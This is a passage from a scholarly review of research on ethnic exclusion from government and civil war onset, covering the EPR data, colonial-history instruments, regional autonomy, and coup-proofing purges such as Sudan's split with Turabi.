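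To compare countries, researchers must compress the positions of all the groups in a country into one number, which loses information. Suppose a group with 70% of the population holds power and the state discriminates against everyone else. The other 30% might be a single group or six groups of 5% each, and the excluded share is 30% either way. But if the index is the size of the largest excluded group divided by the combined size of that group and the rulers, it is 0.30 with one excluded group and 5/75, or 0.07, with six. The excluded share is the better measure if exclusion mainly undermines a government's legitimacy, while the index based on the largest group is better if the danger comes from one strong challenger.

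A country-level measure of exclusion also doesn't show which groups fight. If a government excludes one group and goes to war with another, the war still counts in the regression as evidence that exclusion makes civil war more likely.

### The dispute over minority rule

Before EPR, researchers asked whether war is more likely when an ethnic minority rules. The philosopher Ernest Gellner had argued that nationalists find it intolerable for rulers to belong to a different nation from most of the people they rule. Cederman and Girardin (2007), in *Beyond Fractionalization*, turned this idea into an index called N*, which rises as the groups out of power grow relative to the group in power. In their data on Eurasia and North Africa, countries with a higher N* had more civil wars.

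Fearon, Kasara and Laitin (2007) replied to Cederman and Girardin in the same journal issue, in *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*. They found that Cederman and Girardin had coded the largest ethnic group as holding power in 74 of 89 countries, and a coalition in another 11. Only Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates were coded as having a minority in power. Each country's coding stayed the same throughout the period. War began in 5 of 192 country-years under a minority (2.6%), 51 of 2,837 under the largest group (1.8%) and 5 of 503 under a coalition (1.0%). Gellner's argument predicts this order, but chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

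The regression result depended on the same four countries. The coefficient on N* was 1.74 (standard error 0.66) with them and 0.68 (standard error 2.26) without them. The other 85 countries therefore provided almost no support for the theory, although an estimate this imprecise is not evidence against it.

The coding of a single country could change the results substantially, as Syria shows. Cederman and Girardin treated Syria as a coalition of Sunnis and Alawites, which gave it a predicted risk of almost zero. Fearon and colleagues thought that the Alawites, a minority, dominated the state. This recoding cut the coefficient on N* to a third of its size, because Syria became a case of minority rule without a civil war. They remarked that coders would have been more tempted to see Alawite control if Syria had had a war. Civil war broke out there four years later. The war supports the theory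 that Fearon and colleagues were criticising if Syria is coded as they preferred, but counts against the theory under Cederman and Girardin's own coding.

Iraq is a weak case for a different reason. The Shia majority did not rebel against its Sunni rulers in either of the two Iraqi civil wars in Fearon and Laitin's data. The Kurds did rebel, but they are also a minority, and they have rebelled in Turkey and Iran, where the largest group governs.

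Fearon and colleagues then ran their own test, using the ethnicity of each country's top leader in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They used the top leader because that job matters in every country, while the power of a given ministry varies, and because leaders change often enough to show whether wars begin after a minority takes over. War began in 2.05% of country-years under minority leaders and 1.53% under leaders from the largest group. After adjustment for income, population and the other usual factors, the odds of war beginning were about 34% higher under minority leaders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing years within the same country put the odds at about 2.75 times as high under minority leaders, but that estimate was also uncertain and depended on a few countries in Eurasia and North Africa.

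But a leader's ethnicity is a poor measure of exclusion. Canada has had prime ministers from Quebec without French speakers dominating the state, and Georgians did not dominate the Soviet Union under Stalin, who was Georgian. Fearon and colleagues corrected several cases of this kind, which raised the difference in odds only to 44%. The problem is bigger in sub-Saharan Africa, where leaders came from a minority in almost 60% of country-years because many countries have no majority group. The measure treats a minority president who shares the cabinet widely the same as one who fills it with his own kin. This may be why the comparison within countries found no effect in Africa.

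Fearon and colleagues also warn that minorities may reach high office more easily where people care little about ethnicity, as in Switzerland. Minority rule would then look safer than it would be in a country like Sri Lanka. In *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, Miodownik and Bhavnani (2011) explored a similar idea by simulating two rival groups on a computer. They found that the effect of minority rule could depend on how much ethnicity mattered to people, as well as on government finances and natural resources, though a simulation can only show that such a pattern is possible.

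Later data settled part of the dispute. In *Disaggregating Ethno-Nationalist Civil Wars*, Buhaug, Cederman and Rød compared the strength of each excluded group with that of the group in power, instead of using a single figure for each country. EPR then replaced the fixed codings in every region with ones that could change over time. In 2014, Buhaug and colleagues used EPR to rebuild N*, counting only groups that faced discrimination. The new N* predicted ethnic wars over control of the central government but no other kind of war. The link between exclusion and war therefore doesn't depend on four countries, but the new N* does not establish whether rule by a minority is worse than rule by a majority that excludes everyone else.

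### Three routes to ethnic conflict

In *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) used EPR to compare countries worldwide and argued that ethnic politics can lead to war by three routes.

One route to civil war is rebellion by people outside the government. A government that excludes a larger share of the population faces more potential rebels and has fewer people who regard it as theirs, so the risk of rebellion should rise with the excluded share.

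Civil war can also start with infighting among groups that share power. Each partner has to worry that the others will combine to push it out, and more partners can combine in more ways. The risk should therefore rise with the number of groups in government, even if the government excludes no group.

The last route is secession, which Wimmer and colleagues expected where the central government had ruled people directly for only a short time. Many such countries spent long periods inside an empire. Their people are less used to being governed from the present capital, and some may want to secede even if their leaders hold cabinet posts.

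Wimmer and colleagues estimated a separate risk for each type of conflict. As they expected, a large excluded population predicted rebellion, many power-sharing partners predicted infighting, and a short history of direct rule predicted secession. Ethnic diversity alone did not predict conflict. Together, their measures of ethnic politics predicted war about as well as national income did.

In these results, exclusion accounts for only one of the three routes to civil war. The results also suggest that a government that admits more groups may lower the risk of rebellion while raising the risk of infighting. A regression that lumps all wars together could hide both effects.

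### Discrimination compared with diversity and income inequality

Buhaug and colleagues put the rival measures into the same regression, which covered 1960 to 2005 and included 183 conflict onsets at the threshold of 25 deaths a year. Their political index is the size of the largest group that faces discrimination divided by the combined size of that group and the groups in power. The index leaves out groups that are powerless but face no deliberate discrimination, so it measures something narrower than exclusion.

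To measure economic inequality, they divided the country's average income by the poorest group's, and the richest group's by the country's average. An index of 2 for the poorest group means that its average income is half the country's. The incomes again come from Nordhaus's map for 1990.

The table shows the regression coefficients for all wars and for each type. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

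| Measure | All wars (183) | Ethnic, over territory (55) | Ethnic, over government (42) | Non-ethnic (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest discriminated group | 1.29* | −0.22 | 3.48* | 0.67 |
| Income gap of the poorest group | 0.32* | 0.50* | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Group lost status in the previous year | 0.86* | 1.39* | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Power sharing between groups | −0.03 | −0.77 | 0.86* | 0.06 |
| Ethnic diversity | 0.97* | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.39 |
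| Gini coefficient | −0.004 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02* |

If the largest group facing discrimination is as big as the group in power, the index is 0.5. The odds of any civil war are then e^(0.5 × 1.29), or 1.9 times those in a similar country without discrimination. For ethnic wars over the central government, the odds are 5.7 times as high. The yearly risk of that kind of war is still small, rising from under 0.3% in countries near the bottom of the index to 1.3% in countries near the top.

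The presence of a very poor ethnic group predicted wars over territory, but discrimination against a large group did not. Buhaug and colleagues suggest that group size explains the difference. A large group can hope to take over the government, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. The poorest groups are usually small, so secession is a more realistic aim for them, as it was for the Chechens.

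The result for poor groups is less secure than the result for discrimination. The coefficient for all wars shrinks without Argentina, Russia and Thailand, although the coefficient for wars over territory gets stronger without the outliers. When Buhaug and colleagues replaced their two income measures with a single index of inequality between all groups, the index did not predict any type of war.

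Ethnic diversity predicted civil war more strongly in Buhaug and colleagues' study than in Fearon and Laitin's work. Before Buhaug and colleagues added the group measures, the most diverse countries had nearly three times the risk of the least diverse ones, and adding those measures reduced the coefficient for diversity by only 15%. When they separated the types of war, the coefficient was larger than before for both types of ethnic war, but it was no longer significant because there were too few wars of each type to estimate it precisely.

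The number of deaths required for a conflict to count as a civil war explains much of the disagreement with Fearon and Laitin. When Buhaug and colleagues switched to their list of wars with at least 1,000 deaths, the coefficient on diversity fell to 0.18 and was no longer significant. Diverse countries seem to have more small insurgencies but not more large wars. Discrimination predicted both, and in the data on large wars, countries near the top of the discrimination index had twice the risk of those near the bottom.

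The Gini coefficient predicted non-ethnic wars but not civil war in general. Income inequality between individuals may therefore matter where people fight over class.

Ethnic wars over the central government were more common under power sharing, which is consistent with Wimmer and colleagues' argument about infighting. Under a third of all country-years had power sharing, but among the country-years in which such a war began, over 60% did. Intense rivalry between groups may also make governments more likely to share power, and that rivalry could itself explain the wars.

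### Predicting the wars of 2000 to 2009

A measure that fits past wars well may fail to predict new ones. Buhaug and colleagues therefore fitted two models to the years before 2000 and used them to predict which countries would have a civil war onset in the next decade. Both models included income, population, democracy and recent war. The standard model added diversity and the Gini coefficient, while the group model instead added discrimination, income gaps between groups, loss of status and power sharing.

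They took each country's estimated yearly risk in 1999, p, and converted it into a ten-year risk:

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The model counted as predicting war in a country if its predicted probability of an onset during the decade reached 50%, which requires a yearly risk of about 6.7%. Of the 130 countries, 26 had an onset during the decade.

| | Standard model | Group model |
|---|---|---|
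| Onsets predicted, out of 26 | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 104 peaceful countries | 10 | 9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.73 | 0.76 |

(The article's text gives the group model's success rate as 44%, but 8 out of 26 is 31%.)

The area under the curve is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that had a war than to a randomly chosen one that did not. It does not depend on the 50% cut-off, and would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

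The group model did only slightly better and still missed 18 of the 26 onsets. One of the 18 was in the United States, because the conflict data include the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a civil conflict. Among countries that stayed free of a new war, Ethiopia had the highest predicted risk, at 77%. Predicting peace everywhere would have been right for 104 countries, one more than the group model, but would have missed every war.

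The improvement also can't be credited to exclusion alone, since the group model contains several other measures. And this was not quite a real forecast, because EPR's experts coded the data for 1999 with hindsight.

In *The shape of things to come*, Chiba and Gleditsch (2017) tried to improve the forecasts by adding event data, which are dated records of political events such as protests and clashes. The improvement was modest and inconsistent. The original grievance measures predicted war better than event data alone, so slow-moving conditions such as discrimination seem to provide information about future wars that event data do not.

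### The decline in ethnic civil war after the mid-1990s

If exclusion causes wars, wars should become less common when governments become more inclusive. The years after the Cold War offer a test. Gurr argued that ethnic conflict had been declining since the mid-1990s and would continue to decline because governments were learning to accommodate minorities. Many observers in the 1990s had instead expected ethnic wars to multiply after the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

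In *Predicting the decline of ethnic civil war*, Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig (2017) asked whether Gurr was right about the decline, and for the right reasons. They concluded that accommodation could plausibly account for it. The changes that mattered included minority rights, regional autonomy and a share in central government, along with democratisation and peacekeeping. In a summary of this work, Cederman and Gleditsch report that a model based on accommodation predicts the observed decline well. They add that exclusion remains widespread and has hardly changed in some regions, such as the Middle East.

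These causes are hard to separate. The superpowers also stopped paying for proxy wars at about the same time, and many governments shared power as part of a peace agreement. In those cases, governments may have included ethnic groups because the war was already ending.

Cederman and colleagues' 2010 group-level estimates give a rough idea of how much including more groups in central government could have reduced the rate of new ethnic wars. Excluded groups made up about 68% of the group-years in which a group could have rebelled, and their odds of rebelling were about 3.4 times those of partners in government. If the excluded proportion fell from 68% to 50% and nothing else changed, the rate of new ethnic wars would fall by about 17%. To halve the rate, the excluded proportion would have to fall to about 13%.

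Giving more groups seats in government is therefore unlikely to explain a large decline in rebellion on its own. Better conditions for groups that remained excluded could have mattered as much. In the raw data, excluded groups that faced discrimination rebelled almost four times as often as those with regional autonomy.

### The recent rise in conflicts

The decline did not last. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which helps maintain the list of conflicts that EPR studies use, counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, about twice as many as in 2010 and more than in any earlier year since 1946.

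This increase does not show that exclusion also rose. The Uppsala figure counts every conflict active during the year, so it rises when old wars continue as well as when new ones begin. It also includes wars that have little to do with ethnic exclusion. Part of the growth after 2014 came from the spread of Islamic State, whose fight with each government counts as a separate conflict.

Some recent wars fit the pattern. Tigrayan politicians had dominated Ethiopia's federal government for decades, lost that position in 2018, and were at war with the government by the end of 2020. But a few selected cases cannot show that exclusion became more common worldwide. Showing that would require comparing EPR's codings with new ethnic wars, country by country, over the same years.

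Even a large increase in exclusion would probably explain only part of the rise. If every group that shared power lost its place, the long-run rate of new ethnic wars would increase by about 28%, on the same rough assumptions as before. The short-run increase could be larger, because groups are especially likely to rebel soon after losing power.

Nationalism could also make both exclusion and war more likely. In *Dominant Nationalism and Civil War*, Juon and Cederman study movements that insist on the political dominance of one group. They argue that governments influenced by these movements are more likely to exclude other groups, even when this raises the risk of war. They also argue that dominant nationalists in power can provoke war by attacking members of those groups. Where that happens, some of the wars that follow exclusion may be a response to the attacks.

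## Separating the effect of exclusion from rulers' anticipation of revolt

Rulers choose which groups to exclude, and they usually have a view about which might revolt. If that view guides their choice, included and excluded groups already differed in their risk of rebellion before the exclusion. Comparing their rates of rebellion then mixes the effect of exclusion with the effect of those earlier differences. Controlling for group size, income and past conflict helps only if these variables capture what the ruler feared. A ruler may know that a general is disloyal or that a region is buying rifles, but the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) dataset does not record such information.

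### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose that sharing power always halves a group's risk of rebelling. Half of a country's groups are dangerous, with a yearly risk of 4% if excluded and 2% if included. The other half are calm, with risks of 1% and 0.5%. The difference in rebellion rates that a researcher observes between excluded and included groups then depends on which groups the ruler includes.

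| Groups the ruler includes | Risk among included groups | Risk among excluded groups | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2 |
| The dangerous ones | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| The calm ones | 0.5% | 4% | 8 |

Exclusion doubles the risk of civil war in every row of the table. But if the ruler shares power with the groups most likely to rebel, a simple comparison of excluded and included groups makes exclusion look harmless. If the ruler excludes those groups instead, the same comparison makes exclusion look four times as harmful as it is.

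Rulers may well both buy off groups that might rebel and exclude groups they suspect. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) describes the ruler who buys groups off as an opportunist who would rather keep the state's resources and gives some up only to groups that might fight for them. It also cites Philip Roessler, who argues that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude rival groups to get rid of suspected enemies, mainly because they fear coups.

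EPR records a group's status before war breaks out, but this does not rule out the possibility that rulers exclude groups because they anticipate revolt. If a ruler expects a revolt next year and purges the cabinet now, the data will still show exclusion before war.

Exclusion and war may also share a cause. A badly run government might both shut groups out and fail to keep order, in which case adding a few ministers from excluded groups would do little for peace. *Governance and Civil War Onset* (Fearon 2011), a World Bank report, examines how governance relates to the outbreak of civil war.

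One way to account for rulers' anticipation of revolt is to model it. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* sets out a simple game in which a government decides whether to share power with a challenger that could turn to violence. It then fits a statistical model with the same structure to data on ethnic groups, so that the estimate of who gets power includes the threat of war. The estimate depends on the game being right, and the game does not describe a government that excludes a group out of racial contempt, whatever the risk.

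The alternative is to find something that put some groups in government and left others out for reasons unrelated to the danger they posed.

### British and French colonies

Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016), in *Who Inherits the State?*, looked to colonial history for a cause of exclusion that did not depend on whether rulers expected a revolt. Where they could, the British governed through chiefs and kings whom local people already recognised. The French also used local intermediaries, but chose them for loyalty and made more decisions in the colonial capital. At independence, traditional leaders in British colonies therefore still had followings that they could turn into votes or bargaining power, even in remote districts. Remote groups in French colonies had much less bargaining power.

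This implies that a group's distance from the coast should have reduced its chance of a place in the first independent government more in French colonies than in British ones. The study tests this prediction on 167 groups in Africa and Asia.

The instrumental variable is the product of distance from the coast and the colonial power, which captures how much more distance matters under one empire than under the other. Neither would work alone. Groups far from the coast may rebel more because the police are weak there, and Britain and France left behind different armies, laws and economies.

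Invented figures show how this can isolate the effect of inclusion.

| | Coastal groups | Inland groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies: in the first government | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| French colonies: in the first government | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| British colonies: later rebelled | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| French colonies: later rebelled | 15% | 29% | +14 |

In the British colonies, living inland does not reduce a group's chance of being in government, but it still raises the risk of rebellion by five percentage points. In the French colonies, it reduces the chance of being in government by 30 percentage points and raises the risk of rebellion by 14, nine more than in the British colonies. Being in government therefore lowers the risk by 9/0.30, or 30 percentage points.

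With real data, Wucherpfennig and colleagues estimate two equations together:

inclusion = a₀ + a₁(British) + a₂(distance) + a₃(British × distance) + controls + u

conflict = b₀ + b₁(inclusion) + b₂(British) + b₃(distance) + controls + v

This model is a bivariate probit, in which each left-hand side is an underlying tendency and the event happens when that tendency passes a threshold. The coefficient a₃ measures how much the effect of distance on inclusion differs between the empires, and b₁ is the effect of inclusion on conflict. The terms u and v stand for everything the researchers did not measure. If rulers include groups because of a threat the researchers did not measure, u and v will be positively correlated, because that threat raises both a group's chance of being included and its chance of fighting. The model estimates this correlation and corrects b₁ for it.

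The product of British rule and distance appears in the equation for inclusion but not in the equation for conflict. This omission is the central assumption, and no test on these data can confirm it. The assumption fails if remoteness affected later wars differently in the British and French empires for any reason other than who sat in government. Roads are one possible reason. Another is French military support for friendly governments after independence, which may have mattered most in districts where the government was weak. Wucherpfennig and colleagues have a good answer to the separate concern that each empire picked colonies with a particular kind of ethnic group, which is that the powers often drew borders before anyone had explored the territory.

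Wucherpfennig and colleagues found that inclusion reduces conflict by more than simple comparisons of included and excluded groups show. Their results suggest that governments after independence tended to include groups that were likely to rebel, so earlier studies had understated the effect of exclusion.

### The dispute over indirect rule

Richard McAlexander challenged this account in the *Journal of Politics* in 2020. He reasoned that if indirect rule explains why remote groups got into government, it should do so within the British Empire as well as between the empires. Some British colonies relied on indirect rule much more than others, and remote groups should have done better in the colonies that relied on it more. He measured indirect rule by the share of each colony's court cases that customary courts heard, using figures that Matthew Lange had collected.

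McAlexander reported "the exact opposite first stage finding", where the first stage is the equation for inclusion. He concluded that the difference between the empires came from their policies during decolonisation, not from decades of governing differently.

This would make the central assumption harder to believe, though British rule and distance would still predict inclusion. Decolonisation also settled who commanded the army, how the first elections worked and whether foreign troops stayed, and any of these could affect the risk of war directly.

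Two of the original researchers, Wucherpfennig and Cederman, replied in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* (2022). They objected that a colony's average share of customary court cases does not show which groups the British ruled indirectly. They also argued that McAlexander had treated indirect rule as independent of remoteness, when it was a result of remoteness. Britain ruled indirectly where direct rule was expensive, which was often far from the coast. Across 15 former British colonies, the share of customary cases had a correlation of 0.66 with the population's distance from the coast. Comparing remote groups in colonies with more and less indirect rule therefore removes part of the effect of remoteness. When they corrected for this, the amount of indirect rule no longer made a detectable difference to the effect of distance.

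They added that McAlexander had misread the original argument. Both empires ruled indirectly, but the British differed in doing so through traditional rulers.

The objection about remoteness is strong. The objection about averages also applies to the 2016 study, which gives every group in the British Empire the same value for British rule although practice varied within colonies. After the correction, variation within the British Empire no longer contradicts the theory, but it does not support it either.

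Wucherpfennig and Cederman cite Carl Müller-Crepon's work on 124 West African polities, which found that thirty years into colonial rule, lines of succession were only half as likely to have survived under the French as among centralised groups under the British. So the empires treated local rulers differently long before decolonisation. We cannot tell from this whether that early difference, or something in the last years of empire, decided who entered the first cabinets.

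### A second instrument with 111 African groups

The reply also offers a new test. Britain could govern through traditional rulers only where those rulers had authority over a sizeable territory, and many peoples governed themselves through village councils. Groups that had their own state before colonisation should therefore have been more likely than other groups to enter government after British rule, but not after French rule. The new instrument is British rule multiplied by precolonial statehood, which Wucherpfennig and Cederman took from Jack Paine's data on 111 African groups.

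| | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on being in government** | | |
| British rule × precolonial state, estimated alone | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| British rule × precolonial state, in the joint model | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| **Effect of being in government on conflict** | | |
| Without the instrument | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| With the instrument | −1.36 | 0.53 |

For an excluded group with a 30% chance of conflict, the estimate without the instrument implies that inclusion would lower that chance to about 25%, while the estimate with the instrument implies about 3%. The 95% confidence interval around the 3% figure runs from well under 1% to about 20%.

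Without the instrument, these African data show no clear link between inclusion and peace. The result therefore depends on the instrument, and the evidence that the instrument predicts inclusion is weak. In the joint model, its coefficient is only about one and a half times its standard error. If the true value were zero, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The instrument relies on precolonial statehood having affected inclusion differently in British and French colonies. Wucherpfennig and Cederman point out that statehood's effect was significant in British colonies and that they detected none in French ones, but the joint model does not establish that the two effects differ.

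A bivariate probit produces an estimate even when the instrument is weak, because it also assumes that the error terms u and v are jointly normal. The weaker the instrument, the more the estimate depends on that assumption, and there is no strong reason to believe it holds for 111 African ethnic groups.

Precolonial states might also reduce conflict directly, because strong traditional rulers can restrain their own young men or make deals with the government that their followers will respect. Wucherpfennig and Cederman consider the opposite possibility, that groups with surviving institutions are better at mobilising for war, and correctly note that this would lead them to underestimate the effect of inclusion. But their own results are some reason to worry about a direct reduction in conflict, since in the model without the instrument, groups with a precolonial state had significantly less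 conflict even with inclusion held constant. In the joint model, that difference is smaller and no longer significant, as expected if inclusion explains most of it, but this again depends on the correction.

They also checked whether groups with precolonial states were more peaceful simply because they were richer. Controlling for soil quality, a rough guide to wealth in farming regions, did not weaken the results. They call the findings preliminary and suggest extending the data to Asia.

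The colonial studies make it less plausible that exclusion looks dangerous only because rulers shut out groups that were going to fight anyway. If that were the reason, correcting for it should have shrunk the estimated effect of exclusion, but the effect grew in both studies. The claim that ordinary comparisons understate the danger is much less secure, because it depends on the instrument affecting war only through inclusion, and because the instrument is too weak in the African data.

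### Following the same group over time

Another approach does not rely on colonial history and compares a group's years in government with the same group's years outside it. Anything permanent about the group, such as its homeland or its martial reputation, is then the same in both sets of years. Cederman, Wimmer and Min's 2010 study used country fixed effects, so it still compared different groups within a country.

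One analysis of this kind covers 284 ethnic groups in 44 African countries from 1961 to 2017. It controls for each group's permanent traits and long-run trend, and for anything that affects a whole country in a given year. Groups were 10.7 percentage points less likely to be fighting for control of the central government in years when they had a share of it (standard error 4.1). In the three years after losing their share, they were 9.5 percentage points more likely to be fighting (standard error 4.2). These differences are large, because such fighting occurred in only about 5% of group-years.

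But the first figure includes groups that ruled alone, so part of the difference exists by definition. The outcome also includes every year of fighting, not just the first, so a long war counts many times.

The analysis was mainly about language. Groups were more likely to fight when a change of government brought in people whose languages were further from their own. Accounting for whether the group was in power reduced this effect by about a third. Exclusion may therefore be more likely to lead to fighting when the people in power are more foreign to the excluded, a difference that is missed when groups are classed only as included or excluded.

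Comparing a group with itself over time does not rule out anticipation, because a ruler's fear of the group can rise from one year to the next. If rulers changed their coalitions in response to trouble that had already begun, next year's government would predict this year's fighting. Fighting was associated with a group's linguistic distance from the current government (coefficient 0.074, standard error 0.029) but not with its distance from the next year's government (0.011, standard error 0.032). This is some evidence that rulers were not responding in this way, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

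A remaining problem is that the same struggle can both remove a group from power and leave it with armed men ready to fight on. This happened to the Lari and Bakongo of Congo-Brazzaville in the war that brought Denis Sassou Nguesso's government to power, in which he took the capital by force in October 1997. These data code the group as a junior partner in government until 1997, as excluded in 1998, and as fighting in 1998 and 1999, which on its own would suggest a clear case of exclusion followed by rebellion.

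### Autonomy before and after a first war

If exclusion raises the risk of war, a government might lower it by giving an excluded group control of its own region while keeping central government posts for itself. Critics point to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where regional governments gave separatist politicians offices, budgets and sometimes police. Supporters answer that the critics look mainly at countries that fell apart and ignore the autonomous regions where no conflict followed.

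Cederman and colleagues tested this for the years 1946 to 2009 on groups with a distinct homeland. They counted only wars over territory that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

| Status | Group-years | Onsets | Onsets per 100 group-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares central power, no autonomy | 6,291 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Shares central power and has autonomy | 1,635 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 0.45 |
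| Neither | 10,490 | 100 | 0.95 |

Autonomous groups fought about half as often as groups with neither autonomy nor central power. Unexpectedly, groups with both (the second row) fought more often than groups with autonomy alone. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to the larger and more ethnically complex countries where groups with both tend to live.

The results change once a group has fought the government. The next table gives the odds of a new war relative to groups with the same history but neither kind of power, adjusted for group size, income and other factors.

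| | No earlier war | After a first war |
|---|---|---|
| Shares central power | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Autonomy only | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Before any war, autonomy cuts the odds of civil war by about three quarters, and the difference between its effect and that of sharing central power could be due to chance. After a war, sharing central power still cuts the odds by almost four fifths, but the estimated effect of autonomy is no longer distinguishable from zero.

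Cederman and colleagues attribute this to war's effects on both sides. Rebels who have fought for independence distrust a promise that the government could later withdraw, and having their own ministers in the capital makes the promise harder to withdraw. War also tends to split a movement, so one faction can sign a deal while another fights on. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front accepted autonomy in 1996, but the Moro Islamic Liberation Front rejected it and kept fighting. A regional government can also help a movement that already has fighters and weapons. After India created the states of Nagaland in 1963 and Manipur in 1972, armed groups there raised their demands.

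Their main example of successful inclusion is Nigeria. After the Biafran war, the government declared an amnesty and took the defeated Igbo back into the civil service, and more than forty years later the war had not resumed. They also mention Mali, which gave Tuareg rebel officers senior posts after the rebellion of the 1990s, but it is a weaker example because Tuareg groups rebelled again in 2006 and 2012.

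The evidence for the recommendation to combine autonomy with central power after a war is weaker than the table suggests. Groups with both had significantly lower odds of another war than groups with neither, while groups with autonomy alone did not. But the difference between having both and having autonomy alone was not significant (p = 0.16). Governments may also grant autonomy after a war mainly to rebels they could not defeat. These groups would be the most likely to fight again whatever they received, which would make autonomy look useless.

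Taking away a group's autonomy appears to raise the risk of a war over territory. In the two years after the loss, the odds of such a war were about six times as high, though the confidence interval runs from under 2 to over 20. Other losses of status had no clear effect on territorial war. The 2010 study found a strong effect of downgrading, but it also counted fights over the central government, such as the coups in Togo and Cameroon, so the two results are compatible.

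Cederman and colleagues then used colonial history here too, to correct for rulers' anticipation of revolt. Large groups are better placed to demand autonomy, but France left behind centralised states that rarely granted it. Group size should therefore have raised the chance of autonomy more in former British colonies than in former French ones. Using this difference as the instrument changed the coefficient for autonomy from −0.15 (standard error 0.12) to −0.94 (standard error 0.29). As in the African data, a weak association became strong, but the instrument was weak, significant only at the 10% level. The sample was also too small to reliably repeat the comparison of groups before and after a first war.

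The two uses of colonial history interfere with each other. The 2016 study holds that British rule helped some groups into central government, and the 2015 study holds that it helped some groups gain autonomy. If large groups in British colonies got more of both, the instrument for autonomy also picks up the effect of inclusion in central government, and the estimate cannot show whether autonomy or inclusion kept the peace.

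Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig worked together on the autonomy study and later wrote a book on ethnic inclusion and civil war, *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022). McAlexander, from outside this circle, tried to check the colonial argument, but the attempt ended in a dispute over whether a colony's average supports conclusions about the ethnic groups within it. Records of how each empire governed each group would do more to settle the dispute, and Wucherpfennig and Cederman call for such records.

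## What inclusion costs rulers: coups and infighting

Some rulers exclude ethnic groups even though exclusion may triple the risk of rebellion, and a war would hurt them far more than giving up a few ministries. They may do it out of contempt, or because their followers demand it. The political scientist Philip Roessler argues that some rulers also purge groups to prevent coups, because the people best placed to overthrow a ruler are the ones inside his government.

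Most studies of exclusion and civil war miss the danger of coups because they count a coup as the start of a war only if it causes at least 25 battle deaths. Many coups end within hours and kill few people, so sharing power with a group can look safe in the EPR data even if the group's generals keep trying to seize the presidency. The country-level finding that infighting grows with the number of partners in government reflects only the bloodiest attempts.

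### Why partners in government turn on each other

In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) studies sub-Saharan Africa, especially states where the ruler governs through personal ties and no court or parliament can restrain him. Such rulers often take power with allies who bring their own officers and supporters, so several factions share control of the army and police. Roessler argues that these factions face a commitment problem, meaning that all would gain from a deal, but none can guarantee that it will keep it.

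If a president and a defence minister from different ethnic groups seize power together, they may come to fear each other even if both would rather share the government than fight over it. The minister could use his soldiers to take everything, and the president can't rely on his promise not to, because nobody could punish him for breaking it. The president therefore puts his relatives in charge of the palace guard. The minister can't tell whether this is a precaution or the first step towards arresting him, so he moves his own people into important units. This gives the president more reason to fear a coup than he had at the start. Each man also has a reason to act first, because the one who waits may end up in prison. Cullen Hendrix, in a short notice of Roessler's later book, stresses that measures against a coup can provoke one.

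A purge ends the standoff in the capital. The minister may still rebel, but he has to do it from the provinces, which is slower and gives the president time to respond.

Invented figures show why expelling a partner from government can appeal to a ruler. Suppose the partner has an 8% chance of attempting a coup each year, and half of all attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 4% yearly risk of losing power to him. If the ruler expels the partner, the partner can no longer attempt a coup, but the yearly risk of rebellion rises to 10%. If only one rebellion in ten overthrows the ruler, his yearly risk of losing power falls to 1%. The country now faces a 10% yearly risk of civil war instead of an 8% risk of a coup attempt, and most of the harm from a war would fall on people other than the ruler.

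To test the argument, Roessler combined EPR with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in Africa. He found that excluding a group reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of civil war. Rulers were more likely to exclude the ethnic groups of allies who had helped them take power than other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, those allies' groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as when they had been at the top of the regime.

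That figure is close to what the worldwide data imply. In the 2010 model of Cederman and colleagues, the odds ratios for exclusion (3.36) and for a recent loss of power (5.16) multiply to about 17. The two estimates aren't independent, since both use EPR. Both are also compatible with most such groups not rebelling. At the yearly risk of about 5% estimated earlier for a group just removed from government, only 14% would rebel within three years.

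The figure of sixteen probably overstates the purge's effect, because rulers purge the allies they suspect, and some of these groups might have used force anyway. On Roessler's account, though, many of them would have attempted a coup, which would not have become a long war in the countryside.

Rulers can also protect themselves by setting up rival armed units that watch each other, a practice called coup-proofing. Jonathan Powell (2014) reports in *Trading coups for civil war* that stronger coup-proofing makes coup attempts rarer and less likely to succeed. But a divided army may also fight rebels badly, so this method, too, can lower the risk of a coup while raising the risk of civil war.

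### Sudan's Islamists and the war in Darfur

Roessler (2016) developed the argument in the book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, which draws on long fieldwork in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, took power there in 1989 with the backing of an Islamist movement led by Hassan al-Turabi. The movement had many members from Darfur, in western Sudan, and the government used them to help stop a rebellion that began there in the early 1990s.

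By the end of the decade, Bashir and another leading Islamist, Ali Osman Taha, feared that Turabi's network would take over the central government. Bashir removed Turabi from power in 1999, and the regime split along ethnic and regional lines. In 2003 rebels launched a much larger war in Darfur, and former members of the Islamist movement led one of the two main rebel organisations.

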